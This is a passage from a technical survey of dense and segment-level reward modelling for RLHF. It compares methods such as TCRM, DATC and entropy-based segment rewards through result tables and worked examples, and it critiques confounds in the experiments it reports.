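| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 89.7 / 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 83.4 / 79.7 | 93.6 / 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |
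| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 84.7 |

With Qwen3 32B, TCRM's two extra loss terms raised accuracy halfway through a response from 60.1 to 88.9 percent and left accuracy on whole responses essentially unchanged. Implicit rewards were more accurate than TCRM halfway through with the smallest models, but they improved little with model size and were 6 to 11 points worse on whole responses. They were trained with different software and a learning rate 20 times lower, which may explain some of that gap.

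The improvement with model size is also confounded by a change in batch size. Between 8B and 14B, where TCRM's halfway accuracy rises by 14 points, Nikulkov halved the batch size, which doubles the number of updates. TC-λ, an earlier method with a similar consistency term, improved even more between the same two sizes, from 62.0 to 86.3 percent.

TCRM's halfway accuracy also depends on the dataset. In separate runs with Llama 3.1 8B, it was 84.6 percent on Skywork, 76.1 on UltraFeedback and 66.1 on Anthropic HH. A model can predict the winner from the style of a response's first half as well as its content, so high halfway accuracy doesn't show that the model detects errors when they occur.

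Most of the gain seems to come from lookahead consistency. Used alone at its usual weight, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy halfway through a response from 53.4 to 77.9 percent, while smoothness alone raised it to 61.1 percent. A lookahead weight of 1 cut accuracy on whole responses to 72.8 percent, so a developer should keep the weight small. Nikulkov writes that removing the stop-gradient from the lookahead term hurts accuracy on whole responses faster. The published tables show the opposite at most weights, perhaps because their captions are swapped, so both versions are worth testing.

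### Expected reward is not the quality of the text so far

Take the earlier example in which an answer to the shirt question opens with "Subtract" or "Add", with equal probability. The right price follows "Subtract" 90 percent of the time and "Add" 10 percent of the time, and earns a reward of 2. A perfect TCRM model would give these scores:

| Text so far | Expected final reward | Change from the last token |
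|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.0 | |
| Subtract | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| Subtract, right price | 2.0 | +0.2 |
| Subtract, wrong price | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Add | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Add, right price | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| Add, wrong price | 0.0 | −0.2 |

As in the earlier table, the right price raises the score far more after "Add" than after "Subtract". The wrong price after "Add" lowers it by only 0.2, because the model had already predicted that price. A developer who searched for errors by looking only for large drops would miss this one.

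The scores also depend on which model writes the rest of the response. If a stronger model took over after "Add" and recovered 90 percent of the time, the expected reward would be 1.8, though the text so far would be no better. In TCRM, the continuations come from the training data and may have been written by models quite unlike the one being trained.

Implicit rewards from a DPO model are similar, but they depend on V\*, an average that gives extra weight to high-scoring continuations, instead of the plain average. If the only reward comes at the end of the response, a prefix's implicit rewards sum to V\* at the end of the prefix minus V\* at the prompt. With β at 1, V\* at the prompt is 1.43 in this example, compared with the plain average of 1.0.

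Nikulkov acknowledges that expected outcome and intrinsic quality differ, but argues that the scores are interpretable anyway. In one example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. TCRM's score drops sharply at the mistake, then partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct. In another, the answer to "What is the capital of Italy?" is "It is Rome". The score falls at "It is", which contains no error, and rises again at "Rome". The fall makes sense as a forecast because this reward model prefers direct answers, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a judgement of correctness.

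### Finding the wrong step in a solution

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a step-by-step maths solution, or report that there is none. Its F1 score balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on correct ones. Nikulkov trained TCRM on maths solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right, and marked a step as wrong when TCRM's score fell too far.

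| Model | Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Outcomes | 44.9 |
| Implicit rewards, Llama 3.1 8B | Outcomes | 43.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Steps | 42.1 |
| Attention on the TCRM model | Outcomes | 24.7 |
| TCRM trained on general preferences | Preferences | 23.7 |

TCRM had the highest average of the models trained without step labels, but it beat implicit rewards by only 1.7 points and did worse than them on the easiest of the four problem sets. The best process reward models score much higher. Even the 7-billion-parameter version scores 73.5, so size doesn't explain the gap. Training on step labels doesn't guarantee a high score either. The Skywork model is one example, and two other models trained on step labels scored below 30.

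Nikulkov applied Chan and colleagues' attention method to the same trained network, so only the way of reading out token scores differed. Changes in the prefix score gave 44.9 and attention gave 24.7. In the last row, the same training method scored about half as well on general preferences as on maths, which matters for anyone hoping to use a general chat reward model to check reasoning.

### A reward model that doubles as the value model

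PPO normally holds a reward model and a value model in memory, and the value model needs 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. TCRM can serve as both from the start. Nikulkov tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in two forms that use fewer resources. One kept TCRM frozen in both roles, and the other trained a small adapter on top of it to estimate values.

| | Ordinary PPO | TCRM with adapter | TCRM frozen |
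|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory per GPU (GB) | 75.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Time per step (seconds) | 66.4 | 67.7 | 54.1 |

The resulting language models were no better than ordinary ones. On 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3 Pro chose the TCRM-trained model's answer 33.7 percent of the time and the ordinary model's 34.3 percent. The rest were ties or verdicts that changed when the order of the two answers was reversed. This test used the version with the adapter, which saves memory but not time. The frozen version saves both, and the evidence of its equal quality is a comparable score from a separate reward model.

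This experiment indirectly tests dense rewards, although PPO still received one reward at the end of each response. With the settings Nikulkov used, the advantage of token t is the final score minus the value estimate before it, or v_T − v_{t−1} for the frozen model. This is the sum of the RED rewards from token t onwards, so using good prefix scores as a value model gives the same update as using their differences as token rewards. This suggests that we shouldn't expect dense rewards of this kind to improve much on PPO with a well-trained value model, and that RED's gains may partly reflect how poor the value model was in ordinary PPO.

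### DPO rewards inside PPO

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) first train a model with DPO, then use that model's implicit reward for each token to train the final model with PPO. This method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. It also matched PPO with an eighth of the data and kept improving as the data grew, while PPO levelled off early.

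The theory raises a puzzle about where the gain comes from. Write π_D for the DPO model. If PPO maximises β₁ times that model's log-ratio, with a penalty of strength β₂ for leaving the reference, the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}.$$

When the reward weight β₁ equals the penalty weight β₂, the optimal policy is the DPO model. PPO on these rewards can go beyond that model only by weighting them more heavily than the penalty, which exaggerates whatever DPO learned, or by adding another source of reward. So RTO's lead over PPO is good evidence for the whole method, which includes an additional trained model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving rewards token by token.

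### Asking which way a token should move

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (DATC; Hu, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) avoids intermediate scores. It starts from GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage A, and keeps A but divides it unevenly among the tokens.

The reward model scores the finished response, and one backward pass shows how that final score would respond to a small change in the vector that represents each token. From this, the method estimates C_t(b), how much better or worse the response would score with token b at position t than with the language model's average choice there, leaving the rest of the text as it is. Making the chosen token y_t more likely also makes its alternatives less likely, so the method combines both effects. If p_t(b) is the language model's probability for token b, then apart from a scale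 factor,

$$d_t = p_t(y_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_b p_t(b)^2\,C_t(b), \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{A d_k/\tau}}.$$

Each token's weight w_t multiplies the shared advantage, and the weights average 1. The temperature τ keeps them between 0.25 and 4 in the main experiments, and formatting tokens keep a weight of 1.

Suppose the language model gives "15" a probability of 0.8 and "25" a probability of 0.2, and the reward model's estimate for "15" is higher by 1. Then C is +0.2 for "15" and −0.8 for "25", and d_t is +0.064 if the model wrote "15" and −0.256 if it wrote "25". In a response with a negative advantage, the product A·d_t is positive for the wrong price, "25", and negative for the right one, "15", so most of the penalty goes to the wrong price. As with positive weights in DPO, a correct token in a bad response still loses some probability.

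| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO (%) | AlpacaEval, DATC (%) | Arena-Hard, GRPO (%) | Arena-Hard, DATC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

These AlpacaEval scores are not corrected for length, but DATC produced shorter answers than GRPO late in training with both base models, so length is unlikely to explain its gains on that benchmark. DATC used 6 to 9 percent more GPU time. The DATC figures are means of three runs, while Hu and colleagues give no spread for GRPO. The gains with the instruction-tuned Qwen model are smaller than the variation between DATC runs.

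Hu and colleagues also shuffled each response's weights among its tokens, a control that was missing from TIS-DPO. With Qwen3-14B-Base, shuffling lowered the AlpacaEval score from 49.6 to 32.6 percent and the Arena-Hard score from 39.3 to 27.0, both below plain GRPO, so it mattered in this experiment which token got which weight.

RED did badly in the same experiments, scoring 13.2 percent on AlpacaEval, far below GRPO. RED helped under PPO but hurt here, perhaps because GRPO has no value model that could learn to cancel the noise in an ordinary reward model's prefix scores. P2T, which also uses reward-model gradients but ignores the direction of the update, did about as well as GRPO.

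Seven people also compared the four methods' answers to 120 prompts. DATC's answer won on 78 prompts, GRPO's on 20, P2T's on 18 and RED's on 4. This comparison covers only Qwen3-14B-Base, the model with DATC's largest benchmark gains. DATC also requires a reward model whose tokens match the language model's, because it estimates the effect of swapping one token for another.

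## Training reward models that score segments or sentences

A single token is often too small to judge by itself. Llama 3.1's vocabulary contains fragments such as "Brit", "cod" and "redd", and the value of "Brit" depends on whether the model goes on to write "Britain" or "Britney". A reward model reads from left to right, so it has to score the fragment before it sees the rest of the word. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same problem with phrases: the two words in "Big Apple" mean New York City only in combination.

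Scoring the whole response avoids this problem, but it gives only one reward, at the end, for hundreds of token choices. Scoring segments or sentences falls between scoring tokens and scoring whole responses. Nikulkov suggests pooling token-level rewards over sentences or steps because longer units may also average out some noise.

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the units a reward model can score. Its reward model learns from ordinary response-level labels, and PPO then uses the segment scores to train the language model.

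### Cutting text at unpredictable tokens

The start of a phrase is usually harder to predict than the rest of it. Yin and colleagues measure this difficulty with the entropy of the supervised model's next-token distribution, and they start a new segment at any token where the entropy is above 1.75. In natural-log units, which most code uses, this is the entropy of a choice among about 5.8 equally likely tokens.

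The supervised model splits the responses in the preference data into segments once, before reward training starts, and splits each new response during PPO. Splitting during PPO adds little computation, because PPO already runs the same model to compute the KL penalty.

The rule starts a new segment where the text could continue in many ways, which isn't always where an answer becomes right or wrong. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.69, which is below the cutoff, so a choice between "yes" and "no" never starts a new segment, even when both are equally likely.

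Of the four cutoffs tested, 1.5 gave weaker language models than 1.75, 2.0 or 2.25. The better cutoffs produced segments that averaged 10 to 22 tokens. Yin and colleagues equate this to about 3 to 7 words, but at the usual three-quarters of a word per token it would be 7 to 16 words, which is closer to a clause than a short phrase.

### From segment scores to PPO rewards

The reward model gives segment k a score r_k. If a response has K segments, its overall score is their average:

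$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(e(x,y_w) - e(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is a decomposed response-level model, so the labels still can't show which segment earned the preference.

Suppose the preferred answer to the shirt question is "Happy to help. 25% of 20 is 5, so it costs 15." Entropy is high at "25%" and "so", which gives three segments. The reward model scores them 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8, for an average of 1.0. The rejected answer, "Happy to help. It costs 25", has two segments, scored 0.3 and −0.7, for an average of −0.2. The modelled probability that the preferred answer wins is σ(1.2), or 0.77.

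PPO needs rewards on a suitable scale, so developers usually subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation. Yin and colleagues do this separately for each position in the response. They define the position of segment k as p = k/K, so the last segment is always at 1, and fit two curves to segment scores from 60,000 sampled examples:

$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma.$$

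Each score is normalized to (r_k − Mean(p))/Std(p). Because p depends on K, this can be computed only after the response is complete. Each segment's normalized reward is then split evenly among its tokens.

For the example, let w_μ be 0.5, b_μ be 1 and the standard deviation be 1 everywhere:

| Segment | Tokens | Score | Mean at that position | Normalised reward | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
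| Happy to help. | 4 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| 25% of 20 is 5, | 6 | 0.9 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| so it costs 15. | 5 | 1.8 | 1.00 | +0.80 | +0.16 |

The greeting scores far below the other segments but only slightly below a typical opening, so its penalty is small. The price shares its reward with "so it costs", and if the price were wrong, those words would share its penalty.

### Response, sentence, segment or token

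Yin and colleagues trained reward models on about 700,000 preference pairs from several public datasets, then ran PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The main comparison started from Phi3-mini Instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO. The same code can score tokens, segments or whole responses, depending on the entropy cutoff. A cutoff of zero makes every token a segment, and a cutoff of 1,000 leaves a single score at the end of the response.

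| Unit | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Mean length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1473 | 25.1 | 7.33 |
| Response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2626 | 32.8 | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1940 | 27.2 | 7.58 |

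Segment-level rewards did best on every measure. Sentence-level rewards beat response-level rewards on every measure except the length-controlled win rate, where long answers lowered their score. Token-level rewards beat response-level rewards on the length-controlled win rate and MT-Bench but did worse on the other two measures.

The splitter cut at commas, colons, semicolons and line breaks as well as full stops, so many of the "sentences" were probably no longer than the entropy segments. The two methods may differ more in where they split the text than in how long their segments are.

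With two other starting models, both supervised but not yet preference-trained, segments again came first:

| Starting model | Unit | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini | Response | 19.39 | 19.5 | 7.26 |
| Phi3.1-mini | Token | 22.48 | 23.2 | 7.43 |
| Phi3.1-mini | Segment | 26.19 | 28.5 | 7.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | Response | 21.20 | 18.7 | 7.11 |
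| Llama-3-8B | Token | 23.84 | 26.0 | 7.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | Segment | 25.11 | 30.4 | 7.15 |

Token rewards clearly beat response-level rewards in these experiments. Segment rewards beat token rewards by 3.7 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with Phi3.1-mini, but by only 1.3 with Llama, which used a cutoff of 2.0. Yin and colleagues tested sentence rewards only with Phi3-mini and don't report how much results varied across training runs, so the ranking of sentence rewards is based on one comparison.

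Finer-grained rewards also seem to have preserved maths skills. Phi3-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.6 to 77.8 percent after PPO with response-level rewards, but rose to 84.1 percent with sentence-level rewards, 86.7 percent with segment-level rewards and 87.3 percent with token-level rewards.

In one of two hybrid runs, the segment reward model supplied only its average score at the end of each response. The length-controlled win rate was 27.15 percent, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. The segment model therefore doesn't seem to score whole responses better, and the improvement comes from giving rewards during the response.

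In the other hybrid, an ordinary reward model scored the segments. The win rate fell to 14.39 percent, below the starting model's, and the average answer shrank to 691 characters. This is less surprising given that an ordinary reward model's accuracy is close to chance halfway through a response.

Yin and colleagues also show a few responses coloured by reward. One, an answer about earthquakes, repeats the same sentence several times. The segment model gave the repetitions low scores, while the token model still rewarded some of their tokens highly. Elsewhere the token model favoured parts of words, such as a few letters of "meditation". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often either model makes such errors.

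### How much depends on the normaliser

Under the averaged loss, adding the same constant to every segment score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, as it does with whole-response scores. Training therefore doesn't determine this constant, but it matters a great deal in PPO, which maximises the sum of the rewards. A positive constant adds reward for every extra segment, and a negative constant subtracts it.

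Take 2 away from every score in the example. The total for the full answer drops from 3.0 to −3.0. If "so it costs 15" earned the same 1.8 by itself, its total would drop only to −0.2. PPO would then favour the bare answer, although the reward model's predictions were exactly as before. Some form of normalisation is therefore part of the method, not a refinement. The Phi3-mini results show how much the form matters:

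| Normalisation | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Mean length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64 | 2446 | 29.9 | 7.25 |
| Mean and spread of all segments | 17.34 | 2420 | 31.3 | 7.14 |
| Mean and spread of final segments | 20.30 | 2551 | 29.2 | 7.10 |
| Position-aware | 31.05 | 2257 | 34.0 | 7.65 |
| Response-level baseline | 27.05 | 2164 | 31.3 | 7.46 |

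With global normalisation, the segment method scored lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 than the model did before PPO. Position-aware normalisation scored 13.7 points higher than global normalisation, a difference more than three times the segment method's lead over the response-level baseline.

Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of a typical answer. Answers often open with a greeting, which scores low because it contains little information. Subtracting a global mean makes that score strongly negative, so the model learns to leave out the greeting and becomes impolite.

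That explanation is incomplete. In the example, the three position means average 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from every segment gives −0.45, +0.15 and +1.05. This triples the greeting's penalty, but the total is still 0.75, as with position-aware normalisation.

Averaged over the many positions in a long response, Mean(p) is about b_μ − w_μ, which should be close to the global mean if the curve fits well. Both methods then subtract nearly the same total from the response, and leaving out its greeting is about equally advantageous under either. If the standard deviation were constant, the two methods would favour nearly the same complete responses and differ mainly in when they assign the rewards.

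A change in timing should have little effect on PPO if the value model is accurate. Either the value model was not accurate enough, or dividing by a different standard deviation at each position caused much of the difference. Yin and colleagues did not test the two curves separately.

Their experiment on spreading rewards also suggests that timing matters. Putting a segment's whole reward on one token gives each response the same total as splitting it evenly across the segment's tokens, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.98 percent, compared with 31.05 percent for the even split. The raw win rates were identical, and the single-token version scored higher on Arena-Hard (39.1 to 34.0), so the even split's advantage came mainly from shorter answers. A third version repeated the full reward on every token, which gave long segments more weight in the total. It produced much shorter answers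 and scored 23.0 on Arena-Hard.

This sensitivity makes the comparison between segments, sentences and tokens harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues write that they tuned the baselines to keep the comparison fair, but they don't say whether the sentence and token runs used position-aware normalisation. If those runs used global statistics, the difference in normalisation could account for the whole advantage of segments. Anyone repeating the experiment should fit a separate normaliser for each unit and plot the mean reward by position before starting PPO.

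### Sum, average or learned weights

The rule for combining segment scores also affects the incentive on length, and averaging favours shorter responses. Adding a segment that scores below the current average lowers the response's score, even if readers would find that segment useful. In the example, dropping the greeting raises the average from 1.0 to 1.35, and dropping the arithmetic as well raises it to 1.8.

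Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at their data. In one pair, the prompt is a question about which trees live longest. The preferred response names bristlecone pines and gives an age of about 4,000 years, while the rejected one is about soil and climate. Yin and colleagues note that other datasets may need a different rule.

An advantage of summing segment scores is that reward training and PPO combine them in the same way. The general level of the scores is also no longer arbitrary, because adding c to every score changes the margin by c times the difference in the number of segments. But this means the model can increase the margin by rewarding length instead of content. If preferred responses have four more segments on average, giving every segment a score of 0.25 regardless of content produces an average margin of 1. The policy would then receive a bonus for each extra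 segment during PPO. Preferred responses in UltraFeedback are longer on average, which suggests that this is a realistic risk.

Yin and colleagues train the reward model on the average of the segment scores and then run PPO on their sum, which keeps that shortcut out of the reward model. The drawback is that the normaliser then has to determine how much an extra segment changes the total reward.

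The third option is to learn how much each unit counts. A sentence-level reward model published in March 2025 uses an attention mechanism to combine the sentence scores into a response score for the Bradley-Terry loss. It beat a response-level reward model by 2.7 percent on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses. A language model trained with it outperformed all the baselines on AlpacaEval.

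If the weights add up to 1, as attention weights normally do, the score is a weighted average. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the example scores 1.47. Dropping the greeting and rescaling the other weights raises this to 1.60, a much smaller gain than under a plain average. Learned weights can therefore reduce the penalty for polite or connecting sentences without rewarding them.

When sentences are weighted, the labels also may not separate a sentence's importance from its quality, because a weight of 0.5 and a score of 1 contribute as much as a weight of 0.25 and a score of 2. For reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide whether to reward the score itself or the score times its weight. Multiplying by the weight preserves the response's total, but the weights may change once the model generates later sentences.

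The positive finding on sentences only partly conflicts with the Phi3-mini experiment. Yin and colleagues weighted every sentence equally, so a unit like "Sure," counted as much as the answer. Their sentence version also beat the response-level baseline in raw win rate and lost only after the correction for length. RewardBench measures the reward model, whereas they measured the language model after PPO. The results still conflict on whether finer scoring makes a reward model better at judging whole responses. The RewardBench result suggests that it does, but Yin and colleagues found almost no benefit in their hybrid run.

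### Cutting where the reward changes

Splitting text at punctuation can separate a statement from the words that reverse its meaning. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". A model that scored the first clause separately would mark it as false, although the whole sentence is true.

The method first assigns a reward to every token, then splits the response into segments wherever the reward changes sharply between adjacent tokens. Training ignores segments whose reward conflicts with the label on the whole response. In the rejected answer "25% of 20 is 5, so it costs 25", the arithmetic should have a positive reward, so training ignores it and penalises only the wrong price.

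Li and colleagues describe the choice of segments as a trade-off between two errors:

$$\text{error} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t \in S_k}(r_t - r_k)^2 + c^2K.$$

Here r_t is the true reward of token t, r_k is the reward assigned to all of segment S_k, and c² is the noise in each segment's reward. Large segments hide differences between tokens, while dividing the text into more segments adds noise. Suppose six tokens have true rewards of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, each segment receives the average of its tokens, and c² is 0.5. The error is 6.5 for one segment, 3.0 for six single-token segments, and 1.0 for two segments of three tokens. If the first of the two segments ends one token too early, the error rises to 4.0, which is worse than scoring every token separately.

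The formula favours a middle unit only if the segment boundaries are in the right places, and this method places them using the same token rewards that Li and colleagues consider noisy. They therefore add a neutral zone around the threshold between good and bad tokens, so that small fluctuations don't create new segments. Developers should also be careful with the paper's printed DPO loss, which multiplies the whole logistic term by the mask. The mask excludes a segment only if it multiplies the token log-ratios inside the sum.

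They tested the method on Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO, PPO and rejection sampling, which trains on the best of several sampled responses. Average scores over twelve benchmarks were:

| Training method | Ordinary (%) | With adaptive segments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.26 | 81.10 |
| PPO | 79.23 | 80.44 |
| Rejection sampling | 78.61 | 80.52 |

The model averaged 79.45 percent before this training, so ordinary PPO and rejection sampling had made it slightly worse. With DPO, more than 90 percent of the improvement comes from two benchmarks, BBH and HumanEval, and the HumanEval gain is about five programming problems. Three annotators and GPT-4 also judged comparisons on 1,000 held-out prompts, where the method typically raised the win rate over the starting model by about 10 points.

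These results don't show what response-level labels can achieve on their own, because Li and colleagues trained the reward models on PRM800K and HelpSteer, for which they had step-level or sentence-level ratings. They also didn't test masking random segments, which would have shown whether the method chose the right ones.

### Sentences first, then tokens

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing a noisy response-level reward too finely can amplify the noise. Their method keeps an ordinary reward model and divides its score first among sentences, then among tokens. To estimate each sentence's influence, it replaces the sentence with several alternatives and records how the score changes. A bargaining formula from game theory then sets each sentence's share, and a small network, trained alongside the language model, divides that share among the sentence's tokens.

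All the shares are positive, so the method has the same limitation as dividing the score by attention. The replacement step also accounts for most of the computation.

The comparison of sentence-only, token-only and combined versions is useful for choosing a unit. It used Gemma-2-9B as the language model and PPO on Anthropic HH. GPT-4o-mini preferred the combined version to the sentence-only one by 54.5 to 35.4 percent. The token-only version did better than the sentence-only one, winning 41.6 percent of its comparisons with the combined version. When a reward model was the judge, the sentence-only and token-only versions did about equally well, at 44.6 and 43.5 percent.

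Token-only training also ended with a higher mean reward than sentence-only training, but sentence-only training was more stable. In the early and middle parts of training, it achieved more reward while moving less from the reference model, and it worked better at high learning rates. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that very fine-grained rewards are risky, but it doesn't show that sentence-level rewards produce a better final model.

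### Do segments have to make sense?

Later work also cuts at high entropy but uses different rules. *PRPO* (2026) takes the five highest peaks and drops any that are less than ten tokens from the previous cut. A response therefore has at most six segments, whereas a fixed threshold produces more segments in longer responses. *HISPO* (2026) smooths the entropy with a moving average before looking for peaks. The smoothing lags behind sudden changes, so the boundaries are approximate.

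Some evidence supports using entropy to decide where to cut segments. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on models that reason about images and text, reports that a value model's predictions change more at high-entropy tokens than at the average token. Cutting at high-entropy tokens should therefore tend to separate text with different expected outcomes, even if it misses some two-way decisions.

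Segments may not need to be meaningful phrases. Chai and colleagues grouped tokens into larger actions for PPO while keeping one reward per response. They tried fixed-length groups, random-length groups, phrases from a grammatical parser, and groups based on how predictable the text was. Fixed-length groups worked best, and the method reached ordinary PPO's reward 1.7 to 2 times faster. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) also allows fixed-length segments and doesn't require segments to be complete in meaning.

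Neither method trains a reward model to score segments, so the evidence is indirect. A phrase may be easier to score than an arbitrary run of ten tokens even if both work equally well as units for PPO. Yin and colleagues also did not compare segments cut by entropy with segments cut at random to the same average length, so their gains could come from having a moderate number of rewards, and the meaning of each segment might matter little.

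Dividing an attempt into more segments can help when each segment gets its own feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du et al., 2025) studies this setting. More segments reduce regret (the total reward lost while learning) at an exponential rate if the feedback is a yes or no, but hardly help if it is the segment's exact total reward. Human judgements are usually closer to a yes or no than to an exact total, which is a reason to consider collecting labels on the segments themselves.

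## Collecting preferences over spans, steps and edits

Most of the methods so far infer the quality of a passage from labels on whole responses. A developer can also collect finer-grained feedback directly, by having people or a stronger model mark a faulty sentence, find the first wrong step in a solution, or rewrite only the bad passage in a response.

### Marking errors by type

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in answers to factual questions, using a few Wikipedia passages as evidence. Two workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They usually agreed on whether a clause or sentence contained one, so the researchers fixed a unit for each type of error:

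| Error | Unit | Agreement between two workers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Clause | 83 |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92 |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85 |

Much of the agreement in the last figure could be due to chance. Workers found something missing in 75 percent of the answers, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5 percent of the time.

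Marking errors and ranking answers both took workers about 6 minutes per question. Marking gave more detail but covered only one answer in that time, while ranking covered four answers and gave six pairs.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The models for irrelevant text and factual errors predict whether a unit of text contains an error, and PPO receives a weighted reward of +1 for a unit without an error and −1 for a unit with one. Only the model for missing information is a Bradley-Terry model, trained on comparisons between whole answers.

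Labeling individual clauses removes much of the ambiguity in token rewards, but the choice of +1 and −1 as reward values still influences answer length. A true sentence copied from the passages earns a factuality reward whether or not the reader needs it. When the researchers removed the relevance model, answers became 76 percent longer and contained a lot of copied text.

In a human evaluation on 200 questions, the resulting model made fewer factual and relevance errors than one trained on ordinary preferences. Its answer was more complete 39 times and less complete 19 times. On overall quality it won 61 comparisons and lost 49, a difference that could easily be chance. The baseline also learned from a poor signal, because its reward model picked the preferred answer only 57.2 percent of the time.

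Another experiment in the paper suggests that some of the benefit comes from earlier rewards, even without finer labels. GPT-2's text was scored with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, either once at the end or after every sentence, with the change in score as the reward. The sentence-level version applies the same redistribution as RED to sentences. It reduced toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward, and produced more fluent text. But the two runs used different KL penalties, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

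### Turning disliked passages into edits

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) converts feedback on text spans into preference pairs. Four annotators read pairs of long answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote from source documents. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as a factual mistake or needless repetition, and then chose the better answer.

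The annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. Dividing the total highlighted words by the number of highlights gives about 80 words per highlight, so a "span" here is usually several sentences.

The same Llama model then rewrites the answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, with the annotator's reasons in its prompt. An answer with four disliked passages produces a chain of five versions, a⁰ to a⁴, and each version counts as better than the one before. The researchers regenerated any chain in which a single step changed several places. The final dataset has 277 chains and 1,303 pairs of adjacent versions.

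A response-level loss can learn something local from such a pair because most of the text cancels. Suppose both versions have the same opening and the same ending B, and differ only in a middle passage, which is e′ in the preferred version and e in the rejected one. The DPO margin is

$$m = \beta\Big[\sum_{t \in e'} \ell_{w,t} - \sum_{t \in e} \ell_{l,t}\Big] + \beta \sum_{t \in B}\big(\ell_{w,t} - \ell_{l,t}\big),$$

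where ℓ is a token log-ratio and the last sum matches the ending's tokens one by one. As before, the shared opening drops out, and the pushes on the ending cancel only in part.

What remains can be useful. If both versions of the shirt answer end with "so you save 5 dollars", DPO makes that ending more likely after "it costs 15" and less likely after "it costs 25".

The margins of the chain's adjacent pairs add up to the margin between the original version, a⁰, and the final version, a⁴. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same gradient coefficient. Each intermediate version wins one pair and loses the next, so its two gradient terms cancel if the whole chain is in one batch. The update is then the same as for the single pair of a⁰ and a⁴, apart from its scale.

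The two approaches differ later in training. Suppose the model has a margin of 3 on one of the four edits and 0 on the other three. In the single pair, the total margin is 3, so every edit has a coefficient of βσ(−3), or 0.047β. In the chain, the three unlearned edits still have a coefficient of 0.5β.

CH-Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using the feedback, all starting from the same Llama model:

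| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Supervised training on final versions | – | 1377 | 1353 |
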